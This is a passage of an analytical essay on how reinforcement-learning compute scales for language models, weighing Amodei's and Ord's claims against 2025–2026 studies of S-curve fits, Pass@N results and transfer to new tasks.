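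Longer reasoning has also been worth the extra compute. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) thinks that long reasoning trained by RL is probably the main reason for the faster pace. He adds that some models now keep improving even when they use more compute on a task than they ever did in training.

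Training curves from a second company would strengthen the evidence. Ord argues that other labs' reasoning models are about as good as OpenAI's, so none of them can be scaling much better. This is a weak inference, because two labs can reach the same score with different amounts of compute and different starting models. The starting model does seem to matter. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess and found that each tenfold increase in RL compute produced a larger gain in models with more pre-training data. A smaller experiment in mathematics showed the same pattern. If that holds for large models, the slope OpenAI measured in 2024 is specific to the model it had then, and a lab can get larger gains from RL compute by improving pre-training.

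Better methods can help as well. Cognition built SWE-2 by applying more RL to Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already been through extensive RL for coding. Scores on four coding benchmarks rose by 4.5 to 5.8 points. This shows that Cognition could still use RL to improve a model that another developer had already trained heavily with it, though before-and-after scores can't show the slope of a training curve.

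Ord's conclusion that inference is the only kind of scaling left depends on his premise that pre-training had stalled. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI released for 13 of its models and finds that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. So the premise looks out of date. The finding also makes it harder to judge RL from 2026 models, because their gains may come from either pre-training or RL.

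### How much of training is RL?

Ord's table of costs matters only if RL has become a large part of training, and the public figures on that are patchy. Even for DeepSeek-R1, the best-documented case, two estimates differ widely. Epoch AI put its RL at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations chips perform), or roughly 20% of the compute used for pre-training, while Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75%. Epoch AI also estimated less than 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, but both models had first imitated reasoning written by stronger models, which presumably greatly reduced the RL they needed. Grok 4 is at around 100%, so the 2025 figures differ by a factor of about 10,000.

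The clearest numbers from 2026 cover the size of RL runs and how developers divide the work within them. Each training step for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts of between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 used 512 rollouts per step the year before. For the larger version of MiMo-V2.6, producing the rollouts took 43.8% of the cost, grading them took 12.7%, and updating the weights took the remaining 43.5%.

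Chips run less efficiently in RL than in pre-training because so much of RL consists of generating text. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips achieve 5–20% of their theoretical speed in RL and 15–35% in pre-training. At the midpoints of these ranges, a calculation in RL takes twice as much chip time. A lab would then spend as much money on RL as on pre-training when RL used only half as many FLOP, so it would reach the expensive rows of the table sooner than if chips were equally efficient in both. Labs also pay for more than the final run. Epoch AI found that such runs accounted for a minority of research compute at all three companies it examined, with experiments and other work taking the rest.

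Spending a rising share of the training budget on RL can be efficient. Shen and colleagues calculated from their chess results that the ideal share for RL rose from about 20% at budgets suited to a 50-million-parameter model to 28% at budgets suited to a 680-million-parameter one. These are tiny models playing a board game, so the percentages probably won't carry over to large language models, but the trend is still informative. RL did little for a weak model and became the better use of extra compute as the model improved.

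According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification that this figure includes RL. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to exceed 10^26 FLOP.

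If half of 10^26 FLOP went to RL, that would be about 80 times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, or a little under two factors of ten. On that assumption, most of this year's Claude models arrived with a far smaller increase than Ord's arithmetic seemed to require. McCandlish's explanation is that many recent gains came from better algorithms and not just from more compute. This fits poorly with Ord's assumption that labs would have to keep moving along a fixed line, and with Amodei's hypothesis, which gives clever methods a small part.

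### A straight line and an affordable one

Ord and Amodei don't disagree about the shape of the curve. Ord calls OpenAI's points relatively straight and takes them to be the middle of a longer S-curve. He disputes the cost of following the line. Log-linear growth has diminishing returns, so the line can stay straight long after anyone can afford the next step.

Amodei used the same reasoning later in the interview, when Patel asked why a lab that believed in fast progress wouldn't put most of its compute into training. He gave the example of a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training. Raising the share to 70% would cost another $20 billion and buy only 1.4 times as much training. "Remember the log returns to scale", he said. At the o3 chart's slope, 1.4 times the compute would add about 2 points. The company might do better to spend the money on serving customers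 or hiring engineers. Amodei told Patel that he was talking about diminishing returns "after you're spending $50 billion a year".

Amodei said the numbers were only illustrative, and he was discussing training as a whole, not RL alone. He also expected growth in training budgets to level off eventually, because compute was roughly tripling each year and "at some point you run out of money in the economy".

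If compute triples every year, it grows about tenfold in two years. Amodei guessed that a "country of geniuses" might arrive in one to three years, and over that time compute would grow 3 to 27 times. At the o3 chart's slope, that growth would add 7 to 22 points. A contest score is a crude measure for such a forecast, but the estimate suggests that extra compute alone wouldn't be enough, and that his forecast also depends on better methods and on skills that carry over to tasks the models never trained on.

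## Scaling laws for RL that researchers have measured

Khatri and colleagues, a group working largely at Meta, published a scaling law for RL in October 2025, so Patel was literally wrong when he told Amodei in February 2026 that RL had "no publicly known scaling law". *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) had examined how RL on mathematics scales a month before Khatri's paper, and researchers had been fitting scaling laws to game-playing RL systems since at least 2021. Amodei didn't object to Patel's remark, and pointed to other companies' log-linear charts instead. Patel could still be right in substance if the published laws don't forecast results accurately.

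### An S-curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues model the score of one language model, practising on one set of tasks, as an S-shaped function of RL compute:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

- *C* is the compute spent on RL so far, and *R(C)* is the score at that point.
- *R0* is the score before RL.
- *A* is the ceiling, the score that the model would approach with unlimited RL compute.
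- *Cmid* is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain from R0 to A.
- *B* is the steepness of the climb.

Dividing 1 by the bracket gives the share of the possible gain achieved so far. Early in training, Cmid/C is large and the share is close to zero. The share is one half when C equals Cmid, and it approaches one as C grows. Going from 10% of the gain to 90% takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times if B is 1, about 6,600 times if B is 0.5, and 13 times if B is 1.7.

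The mechanics of RL make this shape plausible, since progress should be slow when nearly all rollouts fail or nearly all succeed.

Suppose a model scores 20% before RL, the ceiling is 80% and B is 0.5. A developer who measures the score from 0.1 to 10 times Cmid will see an almost straight line on a logarithmic axis, rising 15.6 points per tenfold increase in compute. (The line on OpenAI's o3 chart rises 15.5.) The table extends both the S-curve and the line beyond that range.

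| Compute, as a multiple of Cmid | S-curve | Straight line through the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 34% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 66% | 66% |
| 20 | 69% | 70% |
| 100 | 75% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 97% |

The two forecasts are about one point apart at 20 times Cmid, which is twice the compute of the developer's last measurement. Noise could easily hide a gap that small. At 1,000 times Cmid, the line is almost 19 points too high.

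Fitting an S-curve to the same measurements wouldn't necessarily help. A second S-curve, with a ceiling of 100%, a B of 0.39 and a midpoint at 4.4 times the compute, stays within about 1.3 points of the first over the measured range. Beyond that range, it reaches 91% where the first reaches 78%.

This weakens the evidence that Amodei gave, because a log-linear stretch doesn't reveal how near the ceiling is. His comparison with pre-training actually suits the late part of the curve better. Once C is much larger than Cmid, the law simplifies to

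R(C) ≈ A − D / C^B

where D is a constant. The distance to the ceiling then shrinks as a power law in compute, just as pre-training loss shrinks towards its floor. In the example, going from 100 to 1,000 times Cmid cuts that distance from 5.5 points to 1.8. So there is a precise sense in which RL could show "the same scaling" as pre-training, but it comes with a ceiling, and a lab has to train well past the straight stretch to confirm it.

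### Forecasting the second half of a run

For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported as many hours for its first R1 model, but on older chips. The researchers used a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems and held back 1,000 of them for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times.

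The researchers left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise quickly and don't follow the S-curve. They then fitted the S-curve to the data up to 50,000 hours and used it to predict the rest. The fit put the ceiling at 64.5%, and the scores leveled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 100%. When the researchers started the fit at 5,000 hours instead of 1,500, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%.

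The method also worked on a run that mixed mathematics with code, and on Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model, where a fit to the first 16,000 hours predicted the scores up to 45,000. In a series of 16,000-hour runs, the first 8,000 hours were enough to predict the rest. The law therefore does forecast results, but only over a short range, since none of these forecasts extends beyond about three times the hours used for the fit. They help a developer decide whether a run is worth finishing, but they don't predict how good the next model will be.

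The group also tested which design choices raise the ceiling and which only help the model approach it faster. One program generates the rollouts and another updates the weights, and rounding differences lead them to assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In the most striking result, computing the last layer at 32-bit precision in both programs reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing DAPO's loss function, the formula that turns rewards into weight updates, with a newer one also raised the ceiling by a large margin. The larger model, Scout, also had a higher ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's best score using one-sixth as much RL compute.

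Using larger batches and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also slowed progress at first but led to better results later. A lab that picks its methods from short trials could therefore easily pick the wrong ones.

Other choices mostly affected speed. They include how the program averages the loss over tokens and rollouts, whether it divides rewards by their standard deviation, and whether some chips keep generating rollouts while others update the weights.

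However, the same change can apparently raise the ceiling of a weak recipe but only speed up a strong one. After combining the best choices into one recipe, the researchers reversed them one at a time. Nearly every variant ended within two points of the same ceiling, about the margin of error they estimated from three repeated runs. Even undoing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Some recipes had no usable curve, and the group's own starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

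These results partly support Amodei's case. Numerical stability is one of the seven factors he lists, and here it raised the ceiling by nine points. But better loss functions also raised the ceiling, and they are the kind of cleverness he says matters little.

The long run had a steepness, B, of about 1.7, so by the formula the model went from 10% to 90% of its possible gain within a 13-fold increase in compute. The line on OpenAI's chart keeps rising over a 10,000-fold increase. If OpenAI's curves are anything like this steep, training one model on one set of problems can't have produced that line, and new tasks, better recipes or a better starting model must have raised the ceiling along the way.

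### How to spend a fixed number of rollouts

A month after the interview, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, took up a more practical question. A developer who can afford a certain number of rollouts has to divide them three ways:

total rollouts = problems per step × attempts per problem × number of steps

The researchers spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Runs with few attempts per problem improved quickly and then stalled, while runs with many kept improving for longer. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off at 512, even when the researchers tried up to 2,048.

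More attempts help for different reasons on easy and hard problems. The starting model solved each hard problem at most once in 16 attempts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of including a success, and a group of 512 has a 99% chance. Large groups therefore find solutions that small ones miss. On easy problems, which the model already solved 30–60% of the time, large groups mainly made it more consistent.

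Khatri and colleagues found that the number of attempts per problem hardly mattered, but they tried only values from 8 to 32 and suggested that differences might appear with much larger batches.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to the fixed model and the fixed set of problems. They compare it to pre-training, where enlarging a model stops helping unless the data grows too. The best number of attempts also depended on the model and on the size and difficulty of the problem set. Penalties that keep a model's answers varied and close to those of the starting model gave the best results on easy problems, but made training unstable on hard ones. The direction of the rule holds across setups, but a developer has to measure the numbers again for each one.

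### A hundredfold forecast, in video games

The most ambitious forecast comes from *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, an October 2026 Google DeepMind study by Zheng, Lyle and colleagues. They tried to predict the best settings, the best model size and the final performance of a large run from small ones. Their agents are networks much smaller than language models that learn a video game from scratch, either Starpilot, a space shooter, or Craftax, a survival game with dungeons.

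Game scores were hard to predict because they don't rise smoothly as agents learn, so the researchers converted them into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. Two agents play the same fixed set of levels, the higher score wins each level, and the win rates determine the ratings. The ratings rose log-linearly with compute, gaining 241 points per tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax.

The group fitted these lines to budgets between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP and then trained two agents with 10^19. Both finished about 80 points below the forecast, a gap that corresponds to winning 61% of levels instead of 50%. They performed as the law predicts for agents trained with a little under half as much compute. An error of about a factor of two is a good result for a hundredfold extrapolation. The law also had practical value, since the Craftax agent scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the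 best published result before it, though it played 135 billion frames of the game and the earlier agent played 4 billion.

The same study found that in Craftax, the larger of two models was ahead at 10^14 FLOP, behind at three times that, and ahead again at 10^15. The researchers attribute this to agents first learning to fight and later learning to reach the dungeon, at which point they stop fighting. Replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller model had the advantage because it could play more frames for the same compute. Because one source of reward can crowd out another, Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law will hold for every RL environment. The same doubt may well apply to language models, which developers train on mixtures of many environments, but two games are too few to tell.

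### The straight-line fits of 2026

Other researchers have kept to the log-linear form:

score = reference score + slope × log10(C / reference compute)

Shen and colleagues, who studied chess models, say they use it because it describes the part of the S-curve that is visible when a run ends before the curve bends. They ran RL on models of four sizes, and only the smallest, with 20 million parameters, had runs long enough to estimate a ceiling reliably.

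They also connected pre-training and RL in a joint law, where the slope depends on the amount of pre-training data and the reference score depends on the pre-training loss. At their largest reference budget for RL, the models' ranking by pre-training loss almost exactly matched their ranking by score after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This is the closest result in the literature to Amodei's single account of pre-training and RL, though it comes mostly from chess puzzles.

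Meta made a similar claim two months after the interview in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), its announcement of a new model. Meta reported that success on the training tasks grew log-linearly with the number of RL steps, whether measured on single attempts or as the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. Accuracy also rose smoothly on a set of tasks outside the training data.

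This supports Amodei's description, and it comes from a competitor. Meta calls both the RL and pre-training trends predictable, but for RL it gives no formula or slope and counts steps rather than compute. The same announcement has much firmer evidence for pre-training, the only case where it describes a fitted scaling law. Meta fitted the law to a series of small models and calculated that its new methods needed less than a tenth of the compute of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick.

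In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two forms that October. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both forms to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

Up to step 200, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. Both had an R² (the share of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for) above 0.99 for average scores and between about 0.85 and 0.99 for individual benchmarks. The table gives the fitted slopes, converted to points per tenfold increase in compute, and the fitted ceilings. MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests coding, and ACPBench tests planning.

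| Benchmark | Slope, maths only | Slope, maths and code | Ceiling, maths only | Ceiling, maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 100% | 90% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 21.9 | 36% | 47% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.8 | 10.9 | 26% | 36% |
| LiveCodeBench | 2.9 | 4.5 | 100% | 49% |
| ACPBench | 10.5 | 12.9 | 69% | 76% |

Some of these ceilings mean very little. The two at 100% are at the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. For LiveCodeBench in the maths-only run, the fitted midpoint is over a million GPU-hours, far more than the group ran. The ceilings also depend on the unit of compute. When the researchers measured compute in training steps instead of GPU-hours, the LiveCodeBench ceiling in the mixed run fell from 49% to 38%, although the model and its scores were the same.

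After step 200 the maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run flattened, and the S-curve predicted it better on most benchmarks while the line increasingly overshot. Forecasts for mathematics held up well to about twice the compute, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. This was a harder test than the one Khatri and colleagues had set, because it used separate benchmarks and not just held-out problems from the training set. (Whether training in one field improves scores in another is a separate question, on which the same experiments gave mixed results.)

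Cheng, Huang and colleagues also offer a theory of why both laws fit. They treat answering a problem as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out, and assume that after a while RL changes only how often the model chooses a valid strategy. For a simplified case with a single training problem, they prove that the score then stays close to both an S-curve and a straight line over a limited stretch of training. If they are right, a short run should fit both laws well, so a good fit to either is weak evidence about what happens after ten times more compute.

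### What pre-training laws still do better

The most obvious gap between RL and pre-training scaling laws is the range of compute they cover. Khatri and colleagues' longest run covers less than two orders of magnitude, counting from where their fit begins, while the 2020 pre-training law covers eight. The chess and video-game studies cover about four, but with small models and narrow tasks. RL laws are new, though, and pre-training laws weren't well tested at first either. Zheng and colleagues point out that the 2020 paper fitted its curves to existing results and did not check them against larger runs. Other researchers did that later.

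RL also has no common measure like pre-training loss, because a score depends on the tasks in the test. In the table above, the steepest slope is more than seven times the shallowest, even though the starting model and training method are the same. An average of those slopes would depend mostly on the choice of benchmarks. Elo ratings avoid the ceiling of a percentage score, but they only measure an agent's strength relative to others in the same league, not how well it performs the task.

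Neither OpenAI nor Meta has released a fitted RL law with its compute figures, and Anthropic has not published its curves. Patel's objection therefore needs only a small correction. Public scaling laws for RL do exist, but an outsider could not use any of them to forecast a frontier model.

These laws also leave out the effect of adding more kinds of task, on which Amodei's conclusion depends. In the two runs by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, adding 5,000 coding problems to 48,000 mathematics problems raised the fitted ceiling on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, from 26% to 36%. This slightly supports his conclusion, but it compares only two task mixtures, and a scaling law for task variety would need many more comparisons.

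## Does training on many tasks carry over to new ones?

Amodei expects RL to produce general ability mainly because he saw pre-training do so. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and, as he remembers it, did not generalize well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit and began to generalize. He told Patel that RL training is broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and now to "many other tasks". He considered it a "red herring" to treat RL as different from pre-training in this respect.

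In Amodei's example, he would give GPT-2 a list of the floor areas and prices of several houses, and the model would continue it with a plausible price for the next one. If houses of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 square feet cost $200,000, $300,000 and $400,000, a house of 2,500 square feet should cost about $500,000. This is linear regression, which means fitting a straight line to the points. Amodei said GPT-2 did it only roughly, but it had "never seen that exact thing before".

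### What GPT-1 and GPT-2 could do

The original papers support most of this. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) describes training GPT-1 on more than 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance, which Amodei remembered as fan fiction. But the paper presents the model as a success at transfer. GPT-1 beat the best published results on 9 of 12 language tasks, such as answering school exam questions about a passage, after further training on labelled examples of each task. The smallest dataset the paper describes had about 2,500 examples, and the largest had 550,000. So what GPT-1 learned from novels carried over to new tasks, as long as the researchers also trained it on examples of those tasks.

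GPT-2 managed some tasks without task-specific training. Amodei co-wrote the paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), with Radford, Wu and three others. The training text came from links in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, a simple filter for quality. According to *GPT-2 (2019) Paper Notes* (2026), about 45 million links yielded 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100. It matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using the 127,000 training examples that those systems had learned from.

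GPT-2's other results were much weaker. Several are listed in a set of Chinese reading notes that shares the paper's title, *language models are unsupervised multitask learners* (2019). GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the questions correctly on one factual test. Translating from French to English, it scored 11.5 on a standard scale, while the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5. Its summaries of articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random. The notes conclude that generalization to tasks other than predicting text had almost completely failed. That was a fair reading in 2019 but a poor guide to what came next. If RL is now at its own GPT-2 stage, Amodei's comparison would lead us to expect weak transfer.

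The comparison also has a weakness, according to the notes. GPT-2 had more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-1 as well as broader data, and the older systems it beat hadn't trained on the same web pages, so the paper's results don't separate the effect of the data from that of the model. A larger model with broader data began to generalize, but this history doesn't show how much of that came from the breadth of the data.

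### Sutskever's objection

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, co-wrote both GPT papers but draws a different lesson from them. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever pointed out that people have to choose the data for RL, whereas for pre-training the answer was "everything". He had heard that all the companies have teams that produce new RL environments, and he suspected that these teams, perhaps unintentionally, take inspiration from the benchmarks they want the next model to do well on. If the models also generalize poorly, their benchmark scores will overstate how useful they are. He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing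 the second.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorizing every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that the models are like the first student, but even more heavily drilled, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate variations. A programmer trained this way can readily recall every algorithm, but there is no particular reason to expect them to have good judgement about anything else.

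In reply, Patel suggested that pre-training might not generalize any better than RL. It might just already include the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice at nearly everything. Sutskever didn't reject this. He said pre-training's main strengths were the amount of data and not having to think hard about what to include, and that it is very difficult to tell how a model relies on that data. If Patel's suggestion is right, it undermines Amodei's comparison more than the example of the two students does. GPT-2 would have looked general because the web covers so much, and RL would need environments for nearly everything before it looked general too.

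The example of the students is a weaker argument. It illustrates how much a learner gets from each hour of practice, and Amodei concedes that models need far more data than people. He could still be right even if models generalize worse, as long as labs can supply enough variety in training to make up for it. Sutskever offered no measurements, and he has a stake of his own, since his company had raised $3 billion on the promise of a different approach.

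In pretraining, a model can learn things from a web page that it could never have written itself. RL only reinforces what the model produces, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. RL might therefore make a model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do, without enabling it to do new ones.

### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers test this with Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary score for a single attempt. Pass@1024 comes closer to showing which problems are within the model's reach at all. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success is

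1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

RL can raise Pass@1 and lower Pass@1024 at the same time. For example, before RL, a model might solve the easy problem on a two-problem test 40% of the time and the hard one 1% of the time. After RL, it might solve the easy one 90% of the time but never solve the hard one, because the model stops using the unusual approach that the hard one needs.

| Attempts (N) | Pass@N before RL | Pass@N after RL |
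|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 45% |
| 4 | 45% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 50% |

After RL, the model is more than twice as likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but it can solve only half as many different problems. Most users would still prefer it, because they ask once. But the last row is a concern for a developer who hopes that RL will lead to new abilities.

Three studies from 2025 seemed to disagree about how RL changes a model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues) found the pattern in the table, where RL models did better than the models they started from ("base models") when both had few attempts, but worse when both had many. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues) reported that prolonged training widened the range of problems a model could solve, mostly where the base model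 had rarely succeeded. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues) found that RL on mathematics can improve results in other fields, and that it carries over more widely and causes less forgetting than training a model to imitate worked solutions.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues, who also fitted scaling curves to their runs, set out to reconcile these findings in October 2026.

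### One training set, two models

The researchers trained two open models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues. One was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, the model from their scaling fits, and the other was Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Each run had 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, or about 1.6 million rollouts in all. They then tested the models on mathematics and on 14 benchmarks in other areas. The table shows selected scores before and after RL.

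| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| CodeContests | Competitive programming | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse | Calling software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
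| CoQA | Reading comprehension | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, though a few of the changes are tiny. Qwen improved on 8 and got worse on 6, while Gemma improved on 4 and got worse on 10. Improvement in mathematics is therefore a poor predictor of what else a model will gain or lose.

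The two models started from different points, however. Google had already tuned the Gemma model to follow instructions (the "IT" in its name), while the Qwen model came straight from pre-training. Some of Qwen's gains may therefore come from learning to answer in an orderly way. CoQA is the clearest case. Qwen scored 11.8 on it before RL, far below the 55 that GPT-2 scored in 2019, though a modern model with 14 billion parameters is surely no worse at reading than GPT-2. CoQA scores the overlap between the model's words and a short reference answer, so a correct answer in the middle of rambling text gets a low score. Practice at mathematics probably taught Qwen to stop rambling, which may account for a good part of its 42-point gain.

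Some of the losses also look like changes of habit. On a ToolUse question that asked for five facts about axolotls, the original Qwen model made the one correct tool call. After RL, it made the same call, then invented a continuation of the exchange and repeated the call, and the grader marked the response wrong.

Cheng and colleagues also trained both models to imitate 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on all 14 other benchmarks, and Qwen got worse on ten. This is consistent with Huan and colleagues' finding that RL does less damage than imitation. But imitation taught Qwen mathematics much better than RL did, raising its AIME 2024 score to 63.0.

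The Qwen run with 5,000 added coding problems bears more directly on Amodei's claim. The model trained on both mathematics and coding scored higher than the one trained on mathematics alone on 8 of the 11 benchmarks outside those two subjects, including planning (72.1 against 66.1) and common sense about time (71.7 against 63.5). It did worse on tool use and on following instructions, where training on mathematics alone had already lowered scores. A single comparison between two runs is weak evidence, but the result is what Amodei would expect.

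### Wider or narrower reach

To measure Pass@1024, the researchers had each model attempt every problem 1,024 times. These are the results for Qwen after training on mathematics alone. (The sampling settings differed a little from those behind the previous table, so the single-attempt scores do too.)

| Benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
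| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

These results give both camps from 2025 some support. Reach shrank on two benchmarks and grew on three, though the change on CodeContests was negligible. It grew most on BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes to their targets, where the base model rarely succeeded. When coding problems were added to the training, Qwen's Pass@1024 on BoxNet rose further, to 67%, even though neither training set was about moving boxes.

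The AIME results need some caution. Each contest set has 30 problems, and the fall on AIME 2024 comes from two of them, one of which the base model had solved in only three of its 1,024 attempts and the other in only one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 64% of problems. Guessing is even more effective on multiple-choice tests such as GPQA-Diamond, where four options per question mean that it would find the right answer to 99% of questions within 16 attempts. The base model reached a Pass@1024 of 100% on that test, and RL lowered it to 97.5%. A model that has stopped guessing will look as if it has lost ability, which weakens the finding that base models overtake RL models, at least where it rests on final answers alone. Cheng and colleagues mention work by Wen, Liu and colleagues, who found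 that marking the reasoning as well as the answer can change the comparison.

CodeContests and BoxNet are better evidence because a model can't guess a working program or a valid sequence of moves, and they show real gains and losses. One CodeContests problem requires computing a sum over up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the numbers first. After training on mathematics and code, the model never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow. On another problem, successes rose from 0 to 74. Overall, the trained model gained 12 problems and lost 22, while its Pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

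The most striking case is a BoxNet puzzle that Gemma failed in all 1,024 attempts before RL and solved in 749 of 1,024 after RL on mathematics alone. The researchers compared a plan from before RL, which delivered only the red box, with one from after, which delivered all three. Given the 1,024 failures, the original success rate was very probably below 0.3%, but it may not have been exactly zero, so a sceptic can still argue that RL only amplified a rare ability. Even so, an increase from under 0.3% to 73% gives the user what is, for practical purposes, a new skill.

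### A shift among strategies

Cheng and colleagues then looked at how the models solved problems. They took 240 questions, sampled 16 answers to each from Qwen both before and after RL on mathematics, and had another language model group the answers by strategy. Checking every case and simplifying with algebra counted as different strategies, but differences in notation and arithmetic slips did not. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it. However, 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy found in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

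In one coding question, the program has to find places where one pattern occurs close to another. All 16 answers from the base model compared every pair of occurrences. After RL, 11 of 16 answers used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the range left to search.

A strategy can be absent from 16 answers even if the base model sometimes uses it. One that it uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. The 12.7% is therefore an upper limit on how often RL produced something the base model would never have tried, and the true figure could be far lower.

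The theory behind the group's scaling fits, in which a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, needs no new strategies at all. RL favours the strategies that worked on the training problems, and this preference spreads to new problems in proportion to how much they resemble the training ones. In the idealized limit of long training, the model drops every strategy that training doesn't favour and keeps the rest in their old proportions:

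chance of a valid strategy = (old probability of strategies both favoured and valid) / (old probability of all favoured strategies)

Suppose the base model tries strategy A on a new problem 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, and only A works. If training favours A and B, the model drops C and now uses A 10/40, or 25%, of the time. If training favours B and C, the model drops A and can no longer solve the problem, however often it tries. The same mechanism can produce transfer or forgetting, and can widen or narrow the range of problems the model can solve, depending on the training problems, the new problem and how often the model originally used each strategy.

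This explanation fits the mixed results well, but it would fit nearly any outcome, and it's hard to use it to predict which one to expect. It also assumes a fixed library of strategies, so it can't be evidence that RL never adds to the library. Still, it suggests why breadth would help, since a wider mix of training problems is more likely to include some that resemble the new one and need the same approach. That generalization would be narrower than the kind Amodei describes, because it would extend only as far as the new tasks resemble the training tasks.

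### Adding environments

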